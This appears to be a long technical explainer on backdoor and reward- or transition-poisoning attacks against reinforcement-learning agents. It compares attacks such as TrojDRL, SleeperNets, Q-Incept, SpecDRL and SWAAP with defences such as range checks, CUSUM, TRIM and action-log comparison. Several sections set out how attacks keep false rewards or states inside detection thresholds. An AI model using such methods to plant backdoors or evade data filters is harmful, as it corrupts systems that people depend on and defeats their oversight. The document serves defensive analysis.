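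Without the limit, a TrojDRL attacker could succeed by setting the reward to c for Stop and −c for Continue, with c just above 4.5. If γ were 0.99, c would have to exceed 49.5. One version of TrojDRL also forces the agent to take the target action more often during training. This doesn't help under the limit, because it only gives the agent more evidence that Stop is worth 1.

The same reasoning applies to other tasks. Suppose the attacker changes only the reward at the triggered step, and genuine rewards lie between L and U. The false rewards can favour the target action by at most U − L, which is enough only if

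γ × (value after the best alternative − value after the target action) < U − L

Clipping therefore protects decisions with large consequences better than those with small ones. In Breakout, where standing still is often harmless, a false reward of 1 is enough for the attack to work. The two papers' results on the four tasks they share fit this pattern. The table gives success rates, and its second and third columns give the share of training steps with a trigger.

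| Task | Triggered steps, no limit | Triggered steps, in range | SleeperNets, no limit | SleeperNets, in range | TrojDRL, no limit | TrojDRL, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 98.4% | 22.5% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 1.5% | 57.2% | 1.2% |

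The comparison is not exact, because some triggers and target actions differ between the papers. In Safety Car, a simulated robot car, the in-range attacks also had fewer triggered steps. But they had 10 times as many triggered steps in Q*bert and 20 times as many in Highway Merge, and still did much worse, so the limit on rewards is the likely cause.

A check on the range of rewards doesn't always stop an attack. In the Atari game Frogger, the versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL that keep rewards within the range had success rates of 0% and 4% when the trigger was in 0.3% of the steps. When the trigger was in only 0.1% of the steps, their success rates were 46% and 44%.

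The same inequality may explain a weakness of BadRL, which picks the states where the target action reduces the agent's return most. These states also need the largest false reward to make the target action look better than the alternatives. With a hand-made trigger and no limit on rewards, BadRL succeeded in 47% of cases in Q*bert, compared with 98% for TrojDRL.

### Changing the recorded action

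In the example with two actions, the attack failed because Stop led to a bad outcome. The attacker can avoid this by recording a good outcome for Stop. Suppose the agent chose Continue and began to collect rewards. After the run, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded starting state, changes the action from Continue to Stop and sets the reward to 1, but leaves the next state unchanged. Stop now appears to lead to the state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Its value is 1 + 9 = 10, while the value of Continue is 9. Stop has the higher value for any γ, and every reward is within the range.

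Rathbun and colleagues call this adversarial inception, and their practical version of it Q-Incept. The attacker trains a separate Q-network on the agent's genuine experience and uses it to find steps where the agent did unusually well or badly. At these steps the attacker adds the trigger and then does one of two things:

- If the agent did well, the attacker records the target action in place of the real one and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far.
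- If the agent did badly with some other action, the attacker leaves the action as it is and sets the reward to the lowest value seen so far. The agent then learns to expect little from other actions when the trigger is present.

The attacker also adjusts the previous reward, within the range, to limit the effect on earlier states.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the attack makes the target action the best choice whenever the trigger is present, and leaves the best policy unchanged when the trigger is absent. In this form, the attacker knows the true Q-values and can make the environment respond to the target action as if the agent had taken the best one. Q-Incept imitates the idealised attack by editing the records, so the proof doesn't guarantee that Q-Incept will succeed.

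The tests used agents trained with PPO in seven tasks, with five training runs for each. All three attacks had to keep their rewards between the lowest and highest genuine rewards seen so far. In CAGE-2, a simulation of network defence, returns are negative, so a return closer to zero is better.

| Task | Triggered steps | Success, Q-Incept | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL | Normal return, Q-Incept | Normal return, SleeperNets | Normal return, TrojDRL |
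|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 18,381 | 16,840 | 17,617 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 392 | 367 | 366 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 583 | 666 | 671 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 461 | 443 | 455 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.5 | −50.2 | −53.1 |
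| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 14.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Q-Incept had the highest success rate in every task except Breakout, where SleeperNets matched it. Its agents also had the highest normal return in five of the seven tasks. In a smaller test on Q*bert with DQN, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, clean agents earned 13,724 and agents with a trigger in 0.5% of their training steps earned 14,092, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The attack succeeded 93% of the time.

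Most of the attack's success comes from the false actions. When Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept without changing the recorded actions, its success rate in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%.

The attack also needs a minimum amount of poison. In Q*bert, where training took 15 million steps, Q-Incept succeeded 98% of the time when 0.03% of the steps (4,500) had a trigger, but only 21% of the time when 0.01% (1,500) did.

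Highway Merge was the hardest task to poison. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the target action, and a crash ends the run at once. Agents also learn the task quickly, which leaves the attacker little time to train the Q-network. Giving the attacker a fully trained network from the start raised the attack's success rate from 62% to 93%, so a better-informed attacker could overcome much of the difficulty.

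### Can a defender spot the false actions?

Rathbun and colleagues call Q-Incept "extremely hard to detect" because its rewards in Q*bert look like genuine ones, but they measure stealth by the agent's return on the normal task. Q-Incept passes a range check by design, and they ran no other filter on the training data. They did not compare the recorded actions with the ones the agent took, or run a residual check, which might detect that the next state doesn't fit the recorded action.

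If the agent kept its own list of actions, comparing it with the actions in the training data could be very effective. In most tasks, Q-Incept changes the action in about half of the steps it poisons, and in CAGE-2 the share rises to about 87% by the end of training. In Q*bert, a poisoning rate of 0.3% means 45,000 triggered steps, about 22,500 of which would have a false action. The comparison would find all of these mismatches. Normal training should produce none, so there would be no false alarms.

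In 2020, Sun and colleagues left changes to stored actions out of their framework because the agent chooses its own actions and can easily detect that someone has altered them. They describe such an attack as "trivially defended". Rathbun and colleagues also argued in the SleeperNets paper that attacks that interfere with actions are easier to detect than those that change only observations and rewards.

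The defence depends on an action list that the attacker can't alter. Both SleeperNets and Q-Incept assume an attacker with access to the training process, perhaps through a compromised server, so a list on the same server may not be safe. Someone who downloads an offline dataset usually has no independent list.

The timing of the comparison also matters. In the DQN test, the attacker changed transitions after the agent had drawn them from the replay buffer, because poison stored early in training can become less effective as the agent's policy changes. A scan of the stored buffer would have found nothing, so the defender would have to check the data as it reaches the learning algorithm.

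Sun and colleagues also point out that an attacker can get the same effect by changing the action that the agent carries out. Suppose the warehouse robot decides to turn left, but the attacker makes it drive forward, and it reaches the packing table. The buffer then contains "turn left" with the outcome of driving forward, and this matches the robot's own list. However, the attacker has to interfere during the run, before knowing how it will end. Q-Incept's attacker can't do this because it waits until the run is over. A separate record of the robot's wheel movements could reveal the interference.

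In some of the experiments, the trigger would be even easier to find than the false actions. In Safety Car and CAGE-2, Q-Incept's trigger is an extra input that equals 1 in poisoned states and 0 otherwise. A range check on observations would flag every poisoned state if the defender knew that the input should always be 0. Rathbun and colleagues chose this trigger to compare the attacks without complications from its design, so these two tasks provide no evidence that the poisoned observations are hard to spot. In the SleeperNets experiments, the Safety Car trigger instead made the sensors show four vases around the car, although the task has only one.

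The Atari triggers in the SleeperNets experiments have a similar flaw. Each observation contains four consecutive frames, and the attacker marks all four. The next observation repeats three of those frames, normally without the mark, so comparing the shared frames would reveal the tampering.

A defender might also notice Q-Incept because it slows down training, as Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge. On their machine, training ran at 730 steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with SleeperNets, because Q-Incept has to train its own network.

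The only defence they tested was RL sanitization, which cleans the agent's observations and also failed against BadRL. Against an ordinary trigger in Q*bert, it cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while the agent kept a high return. The attacker then ran the cleaning procedure on the trigger and trained the agent to respond to whatever was left. After that, no setting of the defence could block the backdoor without ruining the agent's return. Like the BadRL result, this doesn't show whether filters on the training data would work.

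Few defences seem to check recorded actions. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *BehaviorGuard* that current defences typically rely on reward anomalies to reconstruct triggers. Their own method examines the trained agent's actions rather than the recorded ones. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) says that detectors for these backdoors mostly search observations for triggers.

### Small changes to many rewards

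An attacker can also leave the actions unchanged and try to keep changes to the rewards as small as possible. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor attack that changes only the rewards in the replay buffer. The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's learning algorithm or how the environment works.

The target policy π† behaves normally except in triggered states, where it takes a harmful action. The attacker looks for reward changes Δ that minimise

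Σ Δ(s, a)²

while satisfying

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a

Q again stands for the Q-values under the false rewards, and ε is the required margin. The attacker trains one network to estimate these Q-values and another to calculate the change to each reward. Because an action's value also depends on later rewards, the attacker can spread small changes over many states instead of making large ones in the triggered states.

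The trigger is a state that occurs naturally but rarely, so the training observations contain no artificial pattern for a filter to find. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the trigger is a head angle between 3° and 4°. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by falsifying the angle that the agent observes.

The table shows the settings that Zhang and colleagues highlight. In the CartPole task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

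| Task | Margin ε | Return lost with trigger | Return lost without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4.0 | 70.7% | 0.6% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 82.3% | 2.2% |
| Walker2D | 0.25 | 71.3% | 4.6% |

The attack worked less well at other settings. Without the trigger, agents lost up to 23% of their return in Hopper and 26% in Walker2D, which a developer who knew what return to expect could easily notice. In CartPole, a margin of 0.01 produced almost no backdoor, and agents lost only 5% of their return when the trigger was present.

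Zhang and colleagues also compared the size of the attack's reward changes with that of three simpler attacks on CartPole. Their measure, based on the squared changes, was 1.64 in triggered states, against 4.00 to 9.99 for the other attacks. Across all states it was 1.58, against 1.75 to 3.97. The attack's score was therefore much lower than the best alternative's in triggered states but only about 10% lower overall, because the attack moves much of the tampering to other states.

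The researchers ran no detector and left defences to future work. Smaller changes to rewards are not necessarily harder to detect. CartPole, for example, gives a reward of exactly 1 for every step, so any other reward is false, however close to 1. The attack method also penalises large changes without forbidding them, so a range check might catch some false rewards in other tasks too.

The attack can alter rewards throughout the buffer, which gives a defender many chances to find an altered one. In Hopper and Walker2D, a formula calculates the reward from the robot's movement and the forces it applies. A defender with a trusted record of these could recompute a sample of rewards and compare them with the stored ones. This wouldn't work in a recommender system where the rewards are users' clicks, because the defender has no formula for what a user would have clicked.

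## Can an attack be delayed or spread over time?

An attacker can choose when to tamper as well as what to change. A false reward can reverse a decision made many steps earlier. A change spread over many steps can be too small to stand out at any one of them. An attacker can also supply valid data for months before altering anything. These tactics get past different checks, so a defence against one may do nothing against another.

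### False rewards far from the decision

Suppose the warehouse robot can enter aisle A or aisle B, and A's return is better by 0.5. Fifty steps down aisle B is a checkpoint that appears only once in the dataset. The attacker raises the reward recorded there by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of entering aisle B rises by

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

Aisle B now looks better than aisle A, although every transition near the entrance is genuine.

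This works because the checkpoint has so little data. If the dataset contained ten transitions there, one false reward would raise the average reward there by only 0.1 and the value of aisle B by about 0.06. The route must also lead reliably to the checkpoint. If the robot passed it in half of its runs, the value of aisle B would rise by about 0.30, which is too little to change the decision.

The discount factor determines how far back the harm reaches. At 0.99, a false reward of 1 can reverse a margin of 0.5 from up to 68 steps away. At 0.9, only about 0.005 of that reward would remain after 50 steps, so the attacker would need a false reward of about 97 to reverse the same margin.

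The harm also takes time to appear. Each Q-learning update moves an error back by one step, so the agent needs at least fifty updates, in the right order, before its choice of aisle changes. A defender who notices the change and inspects recent data from the entrance will find nothing wrong. But a filter that scores every transition is just as likely to flag the false reward, because the residual at the checkpoint doesn't depend on how far away the decision is.

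### Small changes that add up

The attacker could instead raise all fifty rewards along the route by 0.013 each. After discounting, the increases add up to about 0.51, again enough to reverse the decision. If the rewards normally have a standard deviation of 0.05, each increase is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

CUSUM, the running total of residuals, is designed to detect persistent deviations like these, but it subtracts a fixed slack at each step, which cancels out smaller deviations. Suppose the defender measures residuals in standard deviations, sets the slack to 0.5 and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. A steady shift of 1 adds an average of 0.5 per step, so the total reaches the threshold in about ten steps. A steady shift of 0.3 has an average drift of −0.2 per step, so the total doesn't build up steadily.

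Random variation can still push the total over the threshold, and it does so sooner when the data is shifted. A standard approximation for independent noise that follows a bell curve gives these average numbers of steps before an alarm:

| Slack | Threshold | No shift | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 940 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 80 | 22 | 7 |
| 0.15 | 11.7 | 940 | 64 | 14 |

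With the slack reduced to 0.15, CUSUM catches the small shift much faster but raises false alarms about 12 times as often. Raising the threshold to 11.7 brings false alarms back down. CUSUM then detects the small shift sooner than with the original settings, but takes longer to detect the large one. If the total restarts with every trajectory and trajectories are short, many trajectories with a small shift will end without an alarm.

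The agent also adds up rewards, but without subtracting any slack. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising every future reward by the same amount raises the return by 100 times that amount. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.015 in this example, could therefore raise the value of a long route by up to 1.5.

A group test like the one for Risky can do better than CUSUM here if the defender picks the right group. The average of 100 rewards has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is three standard errors.

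CUSUM's result also depends on how the attacker arranges the changes. Ten consecutive steps with a shift of 1 bring the total to about 5. If the same ten steps are 100 steps apart, the clean steps between them cancel each increase. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on backdoors in programs that control mobile networks, includes several such arrangements. Its version of TrojDRL puts the trigger in every step of a chosen run. Its version of SleeperNets puts the trigger in one continuous stretch, while BadRL again uses steps with a high attack value. Another attack writes invented transitions straight into the replay buffer. If these don't belong to any trajectory, which is possible, CUSUM has no sequence to follow.

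### How small can each change be?

If the limit on how much an attacker can change each reward is small enough, the attack is impossible, however long it lasts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, calculated such limits for an agent that keeps a table of Q-values. Their attacker can raise or lower every reward by up to Δ.

At most, the attacker can eventually move each Q-value by

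Δ / (1 − γ)

To make the agent prefer a worse action, the attacker can lower the best action's value by this amount and raise the other's by the same amount. Together, these changes must be larger than the gap between the two values. The attack therefore fails in every state if Δ is below

Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action) / 2

For a gap of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, Δ₁ is 0.0025. Below this limit, the agent eventually learns the best policy even if the defender identifies none of the false rewards. The proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrink in a suitable way.

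Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions have clearly different values. Multiplying all rewards by ten won't necessarily help, because an attacker who can use any reward in the valid range can then make changes ten times larger, matching the growth in the gaps.

They also give a higher limit above which an attack is certain to be possible:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) / 2 × (largest gap the attacker has to reverse)

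The experiments tested these limits on a chain of five states with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to keep moving into the wall at the other end. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacks are impossible if the attacker's limit is below 0.0069 and always possible if it is above 0.132. The theory doesn't settle whether attacks are possible between those values, but attacks with a limit of 0.1 succeeded in the experiments.

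### Following the agent as it learns

The simplest reward attack uses a fixed rule that always makes the same change to the same transition. The attacker has to wait for the agent to visit the relevant states often enough, which can take a very long time. Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from and picks one at random in 10% of its steps. It then moves against its current preference 5% of the time. The probability of reaching a state four such moves away is 0.05⁴ on any one attempt, or 1 in 160,000, and each extra move makes reaching it 20 times less likely.

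An adaptive attacker looks at the agent's current Q-values and changes each reward just enough to make the desired action look best. The attacker can lead the agent this way to the farthest target state, change its preference there, and then move on to the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a grid world, the number of steps this takes grows polynomially with the number of states if the attacker targets few of them, whereas their upper bound for the fixed rule grows exponentially.

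Zhang and colleagues counted the steps, out of 100,000, in which the agent's policy differed from the attacker's target. The count was 9,430 for a fixed rule with changes of up to 0.2, and 30.4 for an adaptive attack with changes of up to 1. This comparison overstates the benefit of adapting because the adaptive attacker could also make larger changes. When both methods had a limit of 1, the count was 13 for the best adaptive attack and far higher for fixed rules. With a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attack was no better than a fixed rule.

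The attacker has to choose between a few large changes and many small ones. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar tradeoff for agents that use neural networks. When the limit on each change was high enough, the attacker needed to alter only a small share of the steps.

Large changes are generally easier to find, but in the five-state chain a defender who knows the rules could spot a change of any size, because the same move always earns the same genuine reward. Zhang and colleagues did not run a detector. Their attacker also benefited from an unusually high learning rate of 0.9. Raising a Q-value by 0.45 in one update takes a reward change of 0.5 at that rate, but 4.5 at a rate of 0.1. Against an agent that learns slowly, the attacker would have to make much larger changes or spread them over more steps.

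### Triggers that take several steps

The trigger for a backdoor can also be spread over time. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to assign computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The agent had memory, so its decisions could depend on earlier jobs. The trigger was a pattern in the differences between four to six successive observations, such as a slight fall followed by a large rise. After the full pattern appeared, the agent made poor assignments for three to seven steps and then returned to normal.

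To teach this behaviour, the attacker put the pattern into some of the training data and reversed the rewards that followed it. A reward r became 1 − r, so an assignment that earned 0.9 was recorded as 0.1. The false rewards lay between 0 and 1, as genuine ones did, so they would have passed a range check.

On average, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the agents kept 97.8% of their normal performance when the trigger was absent. The success rate ranged from 91% to 100% across four triggers and five workloads. These results come from a single simulated task.

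Yu and colleagues argue that spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and similar defences are poorly suited to this attack because they examine inputs in isolation. This is plausible, but they didn't test any of these defences. A filter that compares successive jobs might detect the attack. Job sizes had an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and one trigger includes a rise of 90 to 100 from one observation to the next. If this is a rise in job size, as seems likely from the numbers, the two jobs could have sizes of about 153 and 248. Each is about 2.4 standard deviations from the average, which isn't remarkable. But the difference in size between two independent jobs has a standard deviation of about 28, so a rise of 90 or more should occur only about once in 1,400 pairs.

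A defender could also find almost every reversed reward by recalculating each reward from the job's size, its response time and the machine's speed. But as in the traffic attack, the attacker trains the agent, and the user may never see the data.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes BackdooRL, an attack on agents in two-player games that is triggered by a particular series of moves by the opponent. Each move can be legal and ordinary on its own. A defender looking for such a trigger in training data would have to keep the order of the moves and know how long a sequence to examine.

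### Choosing the steps after the run

An attacker who waits until a run is over can see which steps mattered most. Researchers call this an outer-loop attack, and SleeperNets and Q-Incept are earlier examples. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an outer-loop attack called SpecDRL, which is designed to make the poisoned steps influential and consistent with the rest of the run.

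The attacker chooses steps by the return the agent earned from each step onwards and by the temporal-difference error, which Zhao and colleagues also used to choose transitions in CS-GBA. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* uses a related measure, the advantage, which compares an action's value with what the agent would normally earn in the same state.

SpecDRL then places the trigger in the observation features to which the state is least sensitive. It also keeps the false rewards close to what the value estimates imply. Suppose the current state and the next state are both worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. A consistent reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. If the attacker allows an error of 0.2, the false reward must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The large negative rewards that made SleeperNets detectable by a range check would exceed the allowed error.

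SpecDRL reportedly had a success rate close to 100% in 12 Atari games and preserved normal performance. The published abstract describes the attack as hard to spot but gives no detection rates, so it isn't evidence that SpecDRL passes a particular filter. A reward can also agree with the value estimates and still be impossible, such as 0.8 in a game that only gives 0 or 1.

### Starting after a period of valid data

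Some attackers wait because poisoning an untrained agent would keep it from learning its task well. *TooBadRL* checks the agent's performance at regular intervals and starts the attack only when performance has stopped improving significantly. When the attack began immediately, the agent quickly learned the backdoor but never became good at its task, so anyone testing it would have noticed. In most tasks, the attack worked best after a delay of at least 40% to 50% of the training time, and choosing the start time automatically worked about as well as using the best fixed delay.

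Waiting can also help the attacker get false rewards past a range check. In one variant, the attacker sets the false reward to the highest positive value seen during the clean period, which keeps it within the range of genuine rewards.

Neural Cleanse found none of the triggers in the four tasks where *TooBadRL* tested it. RL sanitization reduced a score that combines normal performance and attack success by less than 6%. As with BadRL, these results don't show how a filter on the training data would have performed.

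In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), all the agents in a team first learn their task from clean data. The attacker then retrains one of them on a mixture of clean and poisoned runs. Here too, the clean period is meant to produce a competent team rather than to win a defender's trust.

An attacker may also wait to learn about the environment. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, describe an earlier attack by Rakhsha and colleagues that explores first and then poisons, and note that it is hard to decide when to switch. Li, Zhang and Wu's own attacker learns and poisons at the same time, but must know which next states are possible after each action. The attacker could learn this by watching the agent beforehand.

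With this knowledge, the attacker can replace next states using only states that could really have occurred. Suppose an action leads to state X 90% of the time and to state Y 10% of the time. If the attacker replaces half of the outcomes with a random choice between X and Y, Y's share rises to 30%. As with the forged Risky rewards, only the frequencies would look wrong. Li and colleagues tested the attack in a maze.

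These attacks therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who first behaves well to gain trust. Such a delay can make the attack harder if the agent gives equal weight to all its experience. Suppose the attacker allows 500 genuine attempts at Risky, with an average reward of 0.2, before adding false attempts with a reward of 1. The attacker would need 301 false attempts to raise Risky's average above Safe's 0.5, compared with 31 after only 50 genuine attempts.

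An agent that gives more weight to recent experience loses this protection. If each new reward moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards it, five false rewards in a row raise Risky from 0.2 to 0.53, no matter how long the honest period lasted. A replay buffer that discards old transitions can have a similar effect. Valid data also does little against a backdoor, as the BAFFLE agents showed.

The defender's filter may have the same weakness. Suppose a warehouse firm accepts a month's data if its average residual is no more than 0.3 standard deviations above the reference, then uses the accepted data as the next reference. The attacker sends clean data in the first month and raises the average by another 0.3 standard deviations each month after that. By the tenth month, the average residual is 2.7 standard deviations above the original, and every month's data has passed the check.

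If the firm instead used the average of all accepted months as its reference, the tenth month could differ from the first by only about 0.85. If it always used the first month, the limit would stay at 0.3, and the attacker's good behaviour in that month would have given the defender clean data to compare later months with. But the filter would then also reject data that reflected genuine changes, such as worn wheels or a new floor, so the firm would need another way to confirm those changes before updating the reference.

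## Can a model of the environment expose false transitions?

A fixed reference model, trained only on data that no attacker could reach, can't drift this way. But it still makes errors, and an attacker who knows their usual size can keep the errors on false transitions within that range. Hu and colleagues based an attack called SWAAP on this idea and tested it against a residual check, CUSUM and TRIM. None stopped it at its stealthier settings. However, the agents' losses were often modest, and the poisoned model made clearly larger errors once the agent used it.

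### Planning with a learned model

Most of the experiments attacked TD-MPC2, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. Its world model represents each state as 512 numbers in a latent space. TD-MPC2 has no decoder to turn these numbers back into images or sensor readings, so a person can't easily see whether a prediction is sensible.

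The agent makes a new plan at every step, as *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes:

1. It generates several hundred short sequences of actions, some of them from a learned policy.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the final state.
3. It generates new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the comparison a few times.
4. It carries out the first action of the final plan, then plans again from the state it reaches.

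A small error in the world model can change the plan. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a corner tightly or widely, and the tight turn would take it 2 centimetres into a shelf. A model that is wrong by 5 centimetres predicts that the robot will clear the shelf by 3, so the robot takes the tight turn because it is faster. The same error in the middle of an empty aisle would do no harm. The planner is likely to run into harmful errors because a search through hundreds of sequences tends to pick those whose outcomes the model overestimates.

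A model can therefore become much worse for planning while its average accuracy hardly changes. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a model of the CartPole task. Control became much worse, but the model fitted the validation data as well as before. Lambert and colleagues changed the model directly, so their experiment doesn't show that an attacker could do the same by altering data.

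### From a harmful model to false records

SWAAP tries to get this result through the data. The attacker first looks for a harmful world model that minimises

(real return of an agent that plans with the model) + λ × (the model's prediction error)

where λ sets how much accuracy matters. This is hard to solve because the model affects the return only through the plans it leads to. The attacker therefore alternates between working out how an agent would behave with the current model and adjusting the model to make that behaviour worse. Rakhsha and colleagues had posed a related problem for small tasks in 2020, in which the attacker looks for the transition probabilities closest to the true ones that make a chosen policy the best.

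SWAAP's attacker can only change recorded next states in the developer's fine-tuning data, and can't install the harmful model directly. The attacker picks the transitions that fit the harmful model worst, then adjusts their next states until the developer's usual fine-tuning on the whole batch would push the victim's model towards the harmful one.

This adjustment made the attack more damaging in humanoid-walk, a task where a simulated human figure has to walk. A clean agent earned a return of about 866. Copying the harmful model's predictions into the selected records lowered the return to 727, while the adjusted records lowered it to 521.

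### Why a residual threshold passes the false states

While adjusting the next states, the attacker also tries to keep this penalty small for each one:

( ‖ s̃′ − s′ ‖ − ‖ P(s, a) − s′ ‖ )²

Here s′ is the true next state, s̃′ is the false one, and P(s, a) is the prediction of the clean model, which the defender also uses as a reference. The penalty is zero when the distance between the false and true states equals the model's prediction error. For example, if the model's prediction of the robot's position was 0.2 metres short, the attacker avoids the penalty by moving the recorded position by 0.2 metres.

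The residual then depends on the direction of the change. Moving the record towards the prediction reduces the residual to zero, and moving it away doubles the residual to 0.4 metres. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, a change in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the model's error, so the residual grows by about 41% (a factor of √2). If clean residuals often differ by that much, a threshold loose enough for clean data will also pass most of the false states.

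Attackers have used the same idea against other control systems. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that Khazraei and colleagues trained a program to generate false sensor readings that mislead a system about its own state while keeping the detector's residuals low.

### How much the agents lost

In the main experiments, the attacker altered 500 of the 5,000 fine-tuning transitions. Hu and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and chose fine-tuning settings under which clean data did not make the agent worse. In another version, they replaced the harmful model with random distortions of the true next states and kept the rest of the method. The table shows eight of the twelve tasks. The last two columns give the average residual as a share of the size of the prediction.

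| Task | Clean return | Return, random distortions | Return, SWAAP | Residual, clean data | Residual, SWAAP data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| pen-twirl-hard | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
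| soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

The agents lost between 4% and 25% of their return across all twelve tasks, with a median loss of about 11%. Installing the harmful model directly did far more damage in most tasks. In humanoid-walk it cut the return to 307, so altering data did only a small part of the possible harm.

The random version did more damage than SWAAP in push and about as much in stack-cube and lift-cube, without noticeably raising the average residual. The search for a harmful model added little or nothing in these tasks, but it made a clear difference in dog-run and soccer, where random distortions did little harm.

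The residuals in the table are averages over all 5,000 transitions, and the attacker left 90% of them unchanged. In cheetah-run, the average rose by 0.006, so the residuals of the altered 10% must have risen by about 0.06, twice the ordinary average. A filter that scored transitions one at a time might have found many of them. A test on the whole batch might also have worked, because the rise was about three times the variation between clean batches. The dog-run attack was harder to detect, because the average rose by only 0.001, well within the normal variation of 0.004. It also did more harm, cutting the agent's return by 25%, compared with 4% in cheetah-run. Hu and colleagues report these averages but not the share of altered transitions that a residual threshold would flag.

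The losses also depend on how far ahead the agent plans. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead. In a smaller humanoid-walk test, with ten runs per setting and 1,024 candidate sequences, SWAAP lowered the return from 875 to 656 with three-step plans and from 812 to 87 with six-step plans. This fits the explanation of the attack, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so errors can build up. An agent that plans further ahead than the main victim could therefore lose much more from the same kind of poison.

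### CUSUM found only the cruder attack

A stealth weight between 0 and 1 sets how heavily the attacker weighs the penalty on unusual changes. It was 0.9 in most of the main experiments and 0.99 in humanoid-walk and lift-cube. Hu and colleagues ran CUSUM on two tasks at several stealth weights, using the clean model as the reference.

| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
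|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.99 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

CUSUM was useful against the crudest version of the attack but almost useless against the others, as expected when clean steps separate many of the false ones. The push results are more reliable because they come from 50 poisoned and 50 clean trajectories. Humanoid-walk had only ten of each, so "10%" means a single trajectory. However, random distortions did more harm than SWAAP in push, so it is a poor example of an attack that is both stealthy and especially damaging.

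In Humanoid-walk, CUSUM's AUC was 0.520 at weights of both 0.9 and 0.99, but the attack lowered the return to 521 at 0.9, compared with 775 at 0.99. The return of 521 is less certain because it comes from a smaller test in which individual runs varied by ±332. Still, it suggests that the attacker could have done much more damage in this task without becoming easier for CUSUM to detect. Hu and colleagues chose 0.99 to keep the finished model's errors closer to normal, which matters for monitoring but not for filtering the data.

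At a weight of 0.9, the damage in humanoid-walk also grew with the share of altered transitions. The return was 844 with 1% altered, 739 with 5% and 242 with 30%. Adding clean data reduced the damage only slowly. When the developer fine-tuned on 25,000 transitions, the same 500 altered ones made up 2% of the data, but the return was still 679.

### Why TRIM made the attack stronger

In the TRIM test, the developer dropped the 20% of transitions with the largest residuals, which was twice the share of false transitions. The filter also had a trustworthy reference. Yet in humanoid-walk, at a stealth weight of 0.9, the return was 183 with TRIM, compared with 521 without it.

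Hu and colleagues conjecture that the false transitions lead TRIM to discard clean ones. If TRIM dropped 1,000 clean transitions and no false ones, the false share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. That increase alone seems too small to explain the result, since doubling the share to 20% without TRIM lowered the return only to 317.

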